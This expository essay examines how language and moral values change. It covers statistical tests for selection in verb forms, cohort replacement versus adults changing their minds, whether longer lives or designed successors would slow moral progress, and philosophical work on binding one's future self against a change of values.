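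Speakers may prefer one form of a verb even when the change in its use looks like chance. *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017), the published version of the Pennsylvania study, suggests that speakers probably favour "knit" over "knitted", but too weakly for the effect to stand out from random variation.

### Verbs and the rise of "do"

Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 verbs with two past-tense forms, in a collection of more than 400 million words of American English from 1810 to 2009. They could reject chance as the explanation for six. Four of these moved towards the irregular form ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two towards the regular one ("smelled" and "weaved"). Linguists had expected the regular forms to spread because they are easier. However, 36 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about two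 false alarms by chance, so perhaps two of the six results are wrong.

The irregular forms may have spread because of rhymes. "Dove" became more common as cars made people write "drove" more often, and "quit" gained on "quitted" as "split" became popular. Newberry and colleagues call any bias in copying "selection", and this bias had nothing to do with whether "dove" is a better word than "dived".

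They also studied how "Say they?" became "Do they say?" and "They say not" became "They don't say". In the table, p is the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme.

| Where "do" came in | p in the 2016 preprint | p in the 2017 article |
|---|---|---|
| Questions ("Do they say?") | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Negative questions ("Don't they say?") | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Negative statements ("They don't say") | 0.01 | 0.005 |
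| Negative commands ("Don't say that!") | 0.02 | 0.003 |

The published article used 20,729 examples instead of 16,072, and some figures changed a good deal, but the conclusions stayed the same. Newberry and colleagues suggest that "do" first became common in questions by luck, and that speakers then began to prefer it in statements and commands for consistency. The test doesn't establish this explanation. It detected a bias in statements but not in questions, which doesn't show that the two differ. Chance fluctuations were also strongest in negative questions, so a bias would have been hardest to detect there.

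### Chance and the S-shaped curve

New forms often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users of the old form give it up. This S-shaped curve can appear even when a form spreads by luck alone, though many linguists took it as a sign that something was driving the change. Newberry and colleagues simulated such a form, and its share over time made a jagged line. When they averaged that share over five long periods, as historians do with texts, the line became a smooth S.

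Chance changes a form's share of use least when very few or nearly all people use it, so a form that happens to spread to everyone will tend to spread slowly at the start and the end. Averaging then smooths out the random fluctuations. Historians also tend to study completed changes and leave out the many new forms that briefly gained ground and disappeared.

Blythe (2011) cautions in *Neutral evolution* that although averaging many chance histories that all finish at the same time produces an S-curve, real history happens only once, and nobody had yet calculated how often a single chance history would look like an S. Other simulations produce the curve without chance or any preference for the form itself, for example when speakers favour whatever form has recently become more common. The shape is therefore poor evidence for any particular explanation.

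### Do the results hold up?

In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) found that the test's results depend on how researchers divide the texts into periods. Newberry and colleagues had used between 6 and 13 periods for each verb, varying their length so that each contained about the same number of examples. Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis with 13 different divisions. With most of them, they could reject chance for three to seven verbs, much as before, but not always the same ones. For "snuck", they could reject chance with almost every division into periods of unequal length, but with none into periods of equal length.

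The verb "burn" shows how this can happen. In the original division, writers already used "burned" rather than "burnt" 86 per cent of the time in the first period, so there was little change left to detect. When the data are divided by decade, the share of "burned" starts at 36 per cent and rises to 62 and then 82, a steep increase that the long first period had hidden.

The test can also miss strong preferences. In simulations of 200 years divided into ten periods, it missed more than 90 per cent of cases in which speakers favoured the new form by 10 per cent each year. Such changes finish so quickly that most periods show no change. The test worked well when the advantage was about 4 per cent.

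Karjus later helped to develop a better method, which Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023) present in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*. It looks for the strength of bias and amount of chance that make a verb's whole recorded history most probable, then does the same with the bias fixed at zero, and compares the two probabilities:

λ = 2 ln(probability with bias / probability with chance alone)

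A computer then simulates 1,000 histories in which all change is due to chance. If very few of them give a λ as large as the λ from the real data, chance is an unlikely explanation.

For the same 36 verbs, this method found four whose past tenses were clearly becoming more irregular ("catch", "light", "wake" and "quit") and six whose past tenses were becoming more regular ("learn", "lean", "burn", "smell", "dwell" and "spill"). Only "light", "wake" and "smell" were among the original six. The older test's surprising result, that most of the verbs it picked out were becoming irregular, has therefore not held up in this set. Its broader finding has, because chance is still hard to rule out for most of the verbs. In *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks*, Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) trained a computer to distinguish simulated changes due to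 chance from simulated changes due to bias, and their results for these verbs broadly agree.

In a larger collection of books, Guerrero Montero and colleagues also found a likely reason for some irregular forms, which is that they avoid a clumsy extra syllable, as "bet" avoids "betted". Of 19 verbs ending in "t" or "d" whose irregular past does this, nine were becoming more irregular, compared with 7 of 34 other verbs.

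### How fast words change

The speed of a language change is a separate test of whether it happened by chance. When settlers from Britain and Ireland brought their various accents to New Zealand in the mid-nineteenth century, a single new accent replaced them within about 50 years. Blythe reports that the mix of pronunciations that survived is about what random copying would produce, given how common each one was at the start. But with at least 100,000 speakers, random copying should have taken far longer than two generations. A researcher who checked only which pronunciations survived would probably have wrongly concluded that random copying explained the change.

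Common words change more slowly than rare ones. The biologist Mark Pagel and his team compared the words for 200 common meanings in 87 Indo-European languages. *Across the Curious Parallel of Language and Species Evolution* reports that frequency of use explained half the variation in how fast languages replace words. Every Indo-European language has kept a descendant of the same ancient word for "two", while words for "bird" have changed more often. Erez Lieberman and colleagues found that English irregular verbs become regular at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of their frequency, so a verb that people use 100 times as often lasts about ten times as long.

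Common words may change more slowly because people notice and reject odd versions of them. Newberry and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't depend on rejection. Someone who hears a word thousands of times gets a good sample of how others use it, but someone who hears it twice may pick up whatever those two speakers happened to say. Among the 20 verbs whose changes looked most like chance, the rarer ones did fluctuate more. *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words* finds that the number of synonyms a word has also matters, and mentions that several Romance languages have replaced their words for "girl" much more often than their words for "tree".

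These differences undermined a well-known proposal made in the 1950s by the American linguist Morris Swadesh. He suggested that languages lose their basic vocabulary at a constant rate, about 14 per cent every thousand years, so scholars could date the separation of two languages by counting the words they still share. Rácz, Passmore and colleagues (2019) write in *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms* that languages do not replace their vocabularies at an even rate.

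Suppose that half the words on a list disappear at 25 per cent per thousand years and the other half at 3 per cent. The list loses 14 per cent in the first thousand years, the rate Swadesh proposed. After 5,000 years about 55 per cent of it survives, because the remaining words are mostly durable ones. Someone who assumed a constant 14 per cent loss would estimate that only 4,000 years had passed. Later studies, such as *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics*, still used vocabulary for dating but estimated a separate rate for each word.

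### From words to values

Blythe points out that the models of chance assume the competing forms are equivalent in function and social standing. This is roughly true of many words. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* remarks that "bird" would have been a perfectly good sound for the number two. But if a society swapped its attitudes to theft and generosity, its members would soon notice the effects. A few customs, such as how many days to mourn, may be nearly as arbitrary as verbs. Most values are not, so the 36 verbs, first names and pots are a poor guide to how much of moral history chance could explain.

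People also argue about values far more than about verb endings. A persuasive sermon can move thousands of listeners in the same direction at once, which random copying rarely does in a large population. (Accents are less neutral than verb endings, since people may imitate a group they admire.)

Values are also enforced, and spelling reforms offer a parallel. The Real Academia Española, which regulates standard Spanish, replaced "ss" with "s" in 1763. Guerrero Montero and colleagues found almost no pressure against the old spelling before the reform and strong pressure afterwards. In 1815 the academy replaced "x" with "j" in many words, but writers were already abandoning "x" quickly. An official rule can therefore start a change or merely approve one that is well under way, and the same may be true of a law against duelling. The penalties are very different, however, since Spaniards were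 not imprisoned for keeping the old spelling.

Values are also much harder to count than verb forms. Each "snuck" in a text is an instance of the form being counted, while the word "honour" is only indirect evidence of what people value. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (Karjus, Blythe and colleagues, 2018) shows that word frequencies rise and fall with the topics people write about. Newspapers may print "honour" more often during a war even if their readers care about it no more than before. "Snuck" and "sneaked" also compete for the same place in a sentence, whereas someone can value both honour and mercy. A poll that repeats the same yes-or-no question for decades is more like the verb data, but with only ten polls the result could depend on the choice of periods, as it did for "burn".

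Even so, anyone who says that a value spread for a reason should first check whether chance could have spread it as far and as fast. Ruling out chance doesn't show what the reason was, and it may be an unexpected one, since "dove" probably spread because of cars.

Separated groups should diverge in their values as they do in their speech, because divergence requires only imperfect copying and little contact. But Sapir observed that related languages can change in similar ways even after they separate, and values might too. Two countries that inherited the same religion might later make similar moral changes because they started with the same tensions between their beliefs. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that both had discovered something true.

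It is less certain that frequent use stabilizes values, which the word studies didn't test. Children see people keep or break promises every day, so one bad example should matter little. After a century of peace, they may learn how to treat a surrendering enemy from a handful of stories, so a single popular film could change what they think. But daily use might also weaken a value. Someone who has to fast every week has many more occasions to wonder why than someone who fasts once a year.

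## Do values change because people change their minds or because generations replace one another, and what would very long lives do?

In the worked example that introduced Price's equation, value A became less common only because the young who replaced the old had different values. A society's values can also change while hardly anyone dies, if enough adults change their minds. This can happen much faster than generational replacement, and only replacement depends on how long people live.

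Sociologists call the first process cohort replacement, a cohort being everyone born at about the same time. Suppose that between two dates a share r of the adults die and the same number of newcomers come of age. Then:

change in support = r × (support among newcomers − support among those who died) + (1 − r) × (change among survivors)

This follows because the first population consists of survivors and people about to die, and the second consists of survivors and newcomers. Suppose 40 per cent of adults die and an equal number of newcomers replace them. Some view was supported by 30 per cent of those who died and is supported by 70 per cent of the newcomers. Among survivors, support rises from 40 to 50 per cent. Replacement then adds 16 points and changes of mind add 6, so support in the whole population goes from 36 to 58 per cent.

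Most surveys question different people each time, so researchers can't follow the survivors individually. The demographer Norman Ryder proposed in 1965 that they compare the histories of birth cohorts instead, an idea that has guided researchers ever since, as Fosse, in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, recounts. The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh later gave a simple way to do the sum. He fitted a straight-line formula to the answers:

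support = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The change within cohorts is b multiplied by the years between two surveys, and the effect of replacement is c multiplied by the rise in the average birth year. If b is 0.2 points, c is 0.4 points, and the average birth year rises by 25 years between surveys taken 30 years apart, change within cohorts adds 6 points (0.2 × 30) and replacement adds 10 (0.4 × 25).

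### Age, period and cohort

These two parts are not yet causes. People's views may depend on their age, on events that affect everybody at once, or on when they were born and grew up. Researchers call these age, period and cohort effects, and they cannot fully separate them, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year:

age = period − cohort

Suppose that 30 per cent of people at every age supported some view in 2000, and 50 per cent at every age in 2020. Events may have raised support by one point a year at every age. Or support may rise by one point with each year that people age, while each year's birth cohort starts one point higher than the one before. In any given year, older people would then have gained more from ageing but started lower by the same amount, so support would be equal at every age. Both explanations fit the data, and would still do so if the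 trend continued until 2060.

*Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* remarks that after hundreds, if not thousands, of articles, researchers still hardly agree on how to analyse such data. More surveys can't settle the matter without an outside assumption, for instance that ageing by itself has no effect on the view in question. Firebaugh's formula has the same problem. If everyone became a little more conservative with each year of age and nothing else changed, the formula would show a steady conservative shift within cohorts and an equal liberal shift from replacement, even though the society's average never moved.

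### Generations that keep their views

The General Social Survey, which the University of Chicago has run every year or two since 1972, includes some cases in which public opinion changed mainly because generations replaced one another. In its first year, 42 per cent of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that 55 per cent of those born before 1928 favoured a ban, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 27 to 44 and 25 per cent of those under 27. By 2019 only a quarter of all Americans favoured one, but support within each of these birth cohorts had barely changed.

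The American political scientist Ronald Inglehart based a theory of value change on this kind of pattern. In *The Silent Revolution* (1977), he argued that people form their basic priorities before adulthood and mostly keep them. Europeans and Americans who grew up in the prosperity after the Second World War cared less about order and stable prices than their elders did, and more about free speech and having a say in government. A sceptic could reply that they were merely young. But when these cohorts reached middle age, later surveys still found a clear gap between them and older ones. High inflation made people of all ages more anxious about prices for a time, which was a period effect, but it did not close the gap. (Inglehart's later surveys compared many more countries.)

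### How often adults change for good

A cohort's average can stay the same while its members change their views in opposite directions, so testing whether individuals keep their views requires asking the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 measures of opinion and behaviour in three groups of Americans. The General Social Survey interviewed each group three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

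They wanted to separate lasting changes from passing ones. If people change their minds for good, their second answer should predict their third better than their first answer does. If they only waver around a settled opinion, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

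Here α is a constant, β measures how consistent people's answers are, and φ is the weight on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means opinions are settled, and a φ near 1 means changes last.

In all three interviews, 2,259 people answered a question about whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape, and 257 of them changed their answer between the first and second. If all 257 were wavering, and waverers are equally likely to keep a new answer or go back, about 129 should have kept it at the third interview. Kiley and Vaisey found that 147 did, and they count the extra 18, less than 1 per cent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. This count is arguably too low. The other 110 went back to their first answer, so on the same assumption about 110 of the 147 were wavering too. That leaves 37 lasting changes, or 1.6 per cent of the sample, which is still very few.

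Kiley and Vaisey found that most of the 183 measures showed lasting change in less than 1 per cent of people, and no measure showed it in more than 5 per cent. For 75 measures, including many on abortion, race and gender, they found no sign of lasting change. Where it did occur, it was sometimes concentrated among the young. For example, changes in whether people called themselves liberal or conservative stopped lasting after about the age of 30. But on eight measures, older people changed more. One of these was whether ageing parents should live with their children, which a 20-year-old may never have had to consider.

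Changes in behaviour were more likely to last than changes in private opinion. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, who expect to see him the following week. Some other lasting changes are weak evidence of a change in values. When Obama replaced Bush, people's confidence in the executive branch shifted and did not shift back, but they were now judging a different president.

The method would miss a shock that moved everybody's answer by the same amount, because α would absorb it, and random errors in recording answers make opinions look more settled than they are. Vaisey and Kiley (2021) reanalysed the same data in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, using a different statistical model and treating the three groups separately, which gave them 536 cases. Settled opinions fitted better in 71 per cent of these and lasting change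 in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three measures showed lasting change in all three groups: reading a newspaper, going to bars and keeping a gun at home. This makes it less likely that the first result came from the choice of statistics, but both analyses cover the same people over the same period.

Four years is a short time to observe changes in a person's values. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six surveys that followed people for much longer. It argues that early influences matter but that adults can still change, citing growing evidence that major life transitions alter people's attitudes. This is compatible with finding little change over four years. If 1 per cent of adults, chosen at random, permanently changed their view on some question every two years, only about 2 per cent would change during a four-year study, but about a quarter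 would over 60 years.

### The exception: same-sex relationships

American opinion on same-sex relationships changed too fast to fit this pattern. Downey's *Sexual morality* shows that opposition hardly changed between 1972 and 1990, then fell by almost 50 percentage points in 30 years, and rose slightly after 2020. In the same survey, disapproval of adultery has barely changed in half a century.

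Replacement cannot explain a fall of that size. If adult lives last 60 years, newcomers replace about half of all adults in 30 years. To lower opposition by almost 50 points, opposition among the newcomers would have to be almost 100 points lower than among the people they replaced, so practically everyone who died would have been opposed and practically no newcomer could be. In *Moving a Mountain*, Rosenfeld also stresses that replacement is inherently slow because older people have to die first. Lee and Mutz (2018) followed a national sample from 2008 to 2016 and conclude in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage* that opinion shifted too quickly for new generations to be the only cause.

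The panel evidence is consistent with this, as Kiley and Vaisey found lasting individual change on all six of their questions about gay rights, in a period when Obama and other leading politicians came out in favour of same-sex marriage. Support for legalizing marijuana also rose quickly over the same years, but they found only weak signs that individuals had changed their minds, and they attribute most of the rise to generational replacement.

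In *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021) review earlier studies which found that change within cohorts had mattered much more than replacement, among religious and educational groups of every kind. They suggest that so many adults reconsidered because campaigners began to present the issue as one of civil rights instead of religious morality, more people had openly gay friends and relatives, and some states made same-sex marriage legal. If the appeal to civil rights persuaded many of them, they may have applied an old belief in equality to a new case without changing their ultimate values.

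### Planck's remark about funerals

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because its opponents are persuaded. Researchers who tested this idea have found little evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested the remark on ordinary research instead of revolutions. Of 12,935 leading American life scientists, they identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used keywords, titles and abstracts to find the 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had worked, and compared those fields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

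After a death, papers by the dead scientist's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison fields. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, and the number of these that later ranked among the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent. Most authors behind the increase had published little or nothing in the field before, though they were not necessarily young. They worked on the field's central questions but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere and seldom cited its earlier work.

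This evidence supports Planck's claim that a leader's death makes room for new ideas, but not his claim that a new generation has to grow up first. The people who brought the new ideas were often established scientists from neighbouring fields. They seem to have stayed away earlier because they preferred not to challenge the leaders, not because the leaders controlled grants or journals. However, Azoulay and colleagues found no sign of an influx after a leader's death where relatively many of the leader's collaborators sat on the panels that award grants. A leader's circle may therefore keep outsiders away even after the leader dies.

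The gain was also smaller than it looks, because the newcomers did not publish more in total. Their papers in the field replaced work they would have done elsewhere. The effect came mainly from stars who died relatively young, and was small and uncertain for older ones. Azoulay and colleagues add that powerful leaders may help a field in its early years by keeping its researchers to shared methods, and they draw no conclusion about policy. The result is hard to generalize to morals, where citations don't measure success and everybody is in some sense already in the field.

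### A simple model of longer lives

The formula for replacement shows that longer lives alone would slow the change that comes from generations replacing one another. In a population of constant size, where all adult lives are the same length and equal numbers come of age each year, half the adults are new after 30 years if adult lives last 60 years, and a twentieth are new if they last 600. If 20 per cent of the original adults support a view, 80 per cent of newcomers do, and nobody changes their mind, support rises over those 30 years by 0.5 × 60 = 30 points in the first society and by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points in the second. The second society would need 300 years to gain 30 points.

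The gap narrows if the survivors also move:

| Rise in support among survivors over 30 years | Total rise with 60-year adult lives | Total rise with 600-year adult lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 30 points | 3 points |
| 15 points | 37.5 points | 17.25 points |
| 30 points | 45 points | 31.5 points |
| 60 points | 60 points | 60 points |

The second row shows roughly what would happen if 1 per cent of adults permanently changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction. This is a generous assumption, since real changes of mind partly cancel out. Even so, the long-lived society changes less than half as fast as the other. To gain 30 points in 30 years, it would need support among its survivors to rise by about 28 points. American opinion on same-sex relationships shows that adults can move that far, but answers to most other questions in the General Social Survey suggest that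 they rarely do. In the bottom row, survivors end up agreeing with newcomers, so the length of life makes no difference.

The model assumes that people who live ten times as long have a tenth as many children per year. If they stopped dying but kept having children at the old rate, 100 adults would become 150 after 30 years. The view would have the support of 20 of the original adults and 40 of the 50 newcomers, or 40 per cent of the population, which is still a rise of 20 points. The population could not keep growing at that rate for long. Much of the slowdown therefore comes from having fewer young people, and falling birth rates could cause some of it even without life extension.

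The model also assumes that newcomers remain independent of their elders. In the long-lived society, people who came of age in the past 30 years make up only 5 per cent of adults, and nearly all of their possible role models are older. If newcomers copied their elders more, and as a result only 50 per cent of them supported the view, the rise would shrink from 3 points to 1.5.

### Would long lives slow moral progress?

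Some people fear that radical life extension would hold back moral progress. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave a version of this worry in *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality* (1992), arguing that death makes room for newcomers who see the world for the first time, which no amount of experience can replace. Spelled out, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Much past moral progress came from younger people with better values replacing older ones.
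2. Adults seldom change their basic values.
3. If people lived for centuries, far fewer newcomers would arrive in any decade, and the old would keep their votes and offices.
4. People who lived for centuries would be as set in their ways as adults are now.
5. Nothing else would do the work that death does today.

The evidence for the second premise is good for short periods and for most questions. The third follows from arithmetic if birth rates fall with death rates. The other three are much less secure.

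One reply to the fourth premise is that old people may be rigid because their bodies and brains are ageing, so people who kept the bodies they had at 25 might stay as open as they were then. The panel studies give this little support. Kiley and Vaisey's respondents seemed to have settled many opinions before they were 18, and others by about 30, long before physical decline could explain it. Their views may have settled because they had found jobs, spouses and friends who shared their outlook. A young body wouldn't undo that directly, but it might indirectly. Someone who expects to live for centuries could train for a tenth career at 300 and move among strangers again, and in the longer-running surveys such transitions are associated with changes of attitude. And if 1 per cent of people changed their mind on a given question every two years, about 95 per cent would do so at least once in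 600 years, unless the changes all came from the same few people.

Long lives might also improve judgement, because a voter who expects to be alive in 300 years has a personal stake in the climate, public debt and whether today's wars leave lasting hatreds. But this stake is self-interested, so it mainly affects her instrumental values. It would help where her future self would suffer from today's mistakes. A slaveholder with 500 years ahead of him would have had no such reason to free anyone, and might have valued his property more because he would own it for longer.

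The fifth premise leaves out retirement. If leaders hold back change mainly because others defer to them, term limits could have some of the same effect as death. The best evidence for this reply is the study of dead scientists, in which established outsiders moved into a field once its leader had died. But term limits would leave former leaders alive, along with their allies, who in that study seem to have kept outsiders out of some fields even after the leader's death. Former leaders would also keep their votes, and the limits would have to last for centuries among people with reason to repeal them. Term limits would also change who holds office faster than they changed what the public believes, and the table shows public beliefs.

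One reply to the first premise is that slower change also prevents loss. The formula applies equally whether newcomers' values are better or worse. If 80 per cent of the original adults abhorred torture and only 20 per cent of newcomers did, opposition would fall by 30 points in 30 years with short lives and by 3 with long ones. Long lives would then give people more time to notice the loss and resist it, and many who remembered the last tyranny would still be alive to describe it. So the argument works only if each generation tends to improve on the last. Someone who thinks values drift in no particular direction has no reason to want faster change.

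Even if every premise were true, it wouldn't follow that people should keep dying at the ages they do now. Anyone who drew that conclusion would have to weigh slower moral progress against the lives lost, and would usually reject a similar trade-off elsewhere. For example, few people would oppose a cure for cancer on the grounds that most patients are old and vote the way old people tend to.

### Immortal rulers and designed successors

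The replies look weaker when a few people hold most of the power. In a 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill calls death a natural brake on entrenched values, one that advanced AI might remove. He imagines that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AI to imitate his personality closely. Stalin could then have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last forever if no outsiders interfered. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar effect, though it would not let a ruler copy himself.

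Term limits would not help here, because the ruler would abolish them or hand power to a copy of himself. Values could then change only if the ruler's own mind did, which might still happen through learning unless he edited his mind to prevent it. MacAskill also assumes that the copies would stay loyal to one another. But each would want what Stalin wanted, and if that included sole command, a group of copies might be quite unstable.

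The same essay describes how generational change in values could stop without anyone living longer. MacAskill expects that most future beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences, and that people may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without surveillance, because his subjects would be designed to approve of him. A free society might also entrench its values if parents and companies made sure that all newcomers accepted the prevailing moral norms. He tentatively suggests that Planck's remark may apply to morals, and that progress may need new minds that learn without too much control over their moral views.

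Designing newcomers' values could matter as much as immortality, because the replacement term in the formula multiplies the share of people replaced by the difference between newcomers and those who died. Very long lives shrink the share, and design can reduce the difference to zero. In the earlier society with 60-year lives, half the adults would still be new after 30 years, but if their makers had arranged for 20 per cent of them to support the view, the same share as before, replacement would not change the level of support.

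However, people who could choose their successors' values need not copy their own. Many parents hope their children will be kinder or braver than they are, and a generation that regretted its prejudices could choose not to pass them on. Design would then speed up change, at least until a generation was satisfied with its values. How often design would have this effect depends on how many people want their successors to meet standards they don't yet meet themselves, and on whether those who control the design are among them.

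## Can people bind their future selves against a change of values?

People can try to prevent their future selves from acting on changed values. Derek Parfit imagined a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self.

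In middle age he does lose them, and he tells his wife that he releases her from the promise. Normally that would free her from it. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should still retreat. So if the husband is in his right mind, his wife can refuse him only if she thinks he is not, in the sense that matters, the man she made the promise to. Parfit finds this a natural way for her to think, because she loves the young man she married and feels that giving in would betray him.

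But the same reasoning weakens the young man's claim. Parfit mentions the objection that a person can commit only his present self. If the older man is someone else, the young one has given away another person's estates. The example is also persuasive partly because most readers sympathize with the peasants. A young landlord who feared becoming a socialist could sign a document that kept the land in his family forever, and ask his wife for the same promise. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) argues that the case is more complex than Parfit allows, and that the world he describes might be far more difficult to live in. For instance, a wife who thinks her husband's younger self has gone might wonder whether she is still married.

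### Ulysses at the mast

Precommitment means acting now to restrict or penalise one's own later choices. The usual example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Gandhi's oath to stop after five pills was another. Verbeek (2007) explains that the philosopher Jon Elster defined commitment as acting now so that fewer options remain later. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Krzysztof Pelc (2026) says he often asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

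Parfit thinks the answer is easy for Ulysses, because extraordinary temptation clouds a person's judgement, as addiction does. Both before and after he hears the song, Ulysses wants to get home. The Russian's judgement is clear, but he has stopped wanting what he used to want. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes conflicts over decisions that a person would make differently if he could settle them finally in advance. His description covers both men, but it doesn't determine which side should win.

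People can also abandon a plan without temptation or any change in what they want. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) traces this to how people discount the future. Suppose a man can have a pleasure worth 10 next year or one worth 15 the year after. He gives a pleasure full weight if he can have it now, half weight if it is a year away and 0.4 if it is two years away. Today he plans to wait for the larger pleasure, which he values at 6, against 5 for the smaller. A year later he takes the smaller one, because he now values it at 10 and the larger at only 7.5.

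- Seen from today, the pleasures are worth 5 and 6, so he plans to wait.
- A year later they are worth 10 and 7.5, so he takes the smaller one.

Both pleasures turned out as he expected, and he used the same weights throughout. Strotz proved that only discounting at a constant rate rules out such reversals. If each year of delay multiplied the value by 0.8, the man would prefer to wait on both dates. With any other kind of discounting, someone who foresees a reversal can bind himself in advance or choose a plan that he will follow.

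A waiting period would separate Ulysses from the Russian. If the crew agreed to untie Ulysses only after he had asked every day for a month, he would stop asking once the ship had passed the island. The Russian would still be asking at the end of the month. Delays therefore protect people from temptation but hardly at all from a change of values. The Russian needs an arrangement that holds against his own settled and considered wishes, which is much harder to justify. (Elster came to believe, as he writes in his own *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), that the makers of constitutions mostly bind other people.)

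### Which self should decide?

Under standard decision theory, people should act on the values they have when they choose. The young Russian can do that when he signs the document, and his older self can do it when he tries to revoke it, so the theory doesn't help his wife choose between them.

She might side with the self who will live with the result, since the older man is the one who will lose the estates. As a general rule, though, this makes values too easy to give up. A woman in an oppressive society could please her later self by learning to approve of the oppression. Later approval may also be a product of the choice itself, a worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about government "nudges" and that Pettigrew discusses. If a policy changes people's values, they may approve of it only because of that change.

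She might instead side with whichever self is better informed. If the older man has learned that the gift would ruin the peasants, his younger self would want to know. But if he has merely grown fond of comfort, his longer experience gives him no special authority to decide how the land is used.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives all the selves a say. He had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, in which the present self makes the decisions on behalf of all. It should choose the option with the highest value of:

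V = sum over possible outcomes of [probability × (α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ)]

Each U is the utility that one self assigns to the outcome, and each α is that self's weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probabilities are the present self's, because all the selves want to be right about the facts, even though their values differ.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2 and conservation at 6. If she joins the police, she expects to take on her colleagues' values and rate the job at 18. If she chooses conservation, her rating of it will stay at 6. If she gives her future self in the police a weight of α, police work is worth 2(1 − α) + 18α, or 2 + 16α.

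| Weight on her future self in the police | Value of police work | Value of conservation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 6 | Conservation |
| 0.25 | 6 | 6 | Either |
| 0.33 | 7.3 | 6 | Police |

The answer depends on how much weight each past, present and future self gets, which Pettigrew does not specify exactly. He thinks a person may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her. He also suggests giving more weight to selves whose values, on the matter at hand, are close to her present ones. This stops a future self from outvoting the present one merely by wanting something intensely enough, because the more extreme his values become, the less weight he gets. Pettigrew uses this to explain why a man may sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, even though he expects to prefer giving it to his children when he retires.

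Closeness to present values is a doubtful standard, however, because a bigot could use it to ignore the tolerant man he might become. The rule also doesn't settle the Russian's case. Suppose the young man rates the gift at 10 and keeping the land at 2, while the older man rates them at 0 and 12. Each gives his own values a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. The young man then rates the gift at 7 and keeping the land at 5, while the older man rates them at 3 and 9. They still disagree after following the rule, so his wife still has to choose between them.

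Pettigrew also shows that the answer can depend on how much detail someone uses to describe the options. In an invented example, adopting a girl scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he divides adopting into having an introverted daughter and having an extroverted one, its score falls to 0, although each future self still rates parenthood as a whole at 2. He replies that one level of description must be the right one, but people still have to work out which.

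### Values that people cannot judge in advance

The formula needs numbers that a person may be unable to supply. Paul argues that people cannot know what some experiences will be like before having them, so they cannot know how much those experiences will be worth. For example, a woman without children cannot imagine what it would be like to love a particular child of her own. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short version of his argument, adds the example of emigrants, whose values tend to shift towards those of their new country.

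Pettigrew's framework lets the woman treat her future values as one more uncertain fact. If half the parents she resembles say that children became the centre of their lives, she can give that outcome a probability of one half. Paul objects that this relies on statistics about strangers instead of the woman's own point of view. Paul suggests that she ask whether she wants to discover the new life and the person she would become in it. This helps someone who is curious about parenthood, but it doesn't help the young Russian, who has no wish to discover what it is like to be a contented landlord.

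The philosopher Agnes Callard uses the word "aspiration" for the effort to acquire a value one doesn't yet have. A student might take a class in classical music, though symphonies still bore her, because she suspects that she is missing something. Her present values can't fully explain the effort, and she can't yet say what is good about the music. Callard thinks the student acts on a partial grasp of a value that she will understand properly later. That gives her later self some authority, because she is working to become that person, whereas the Russian is trying not to become his later self. This is one reason to treat the two cases differently, though people can also aspire to something bad.

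### The contented patient

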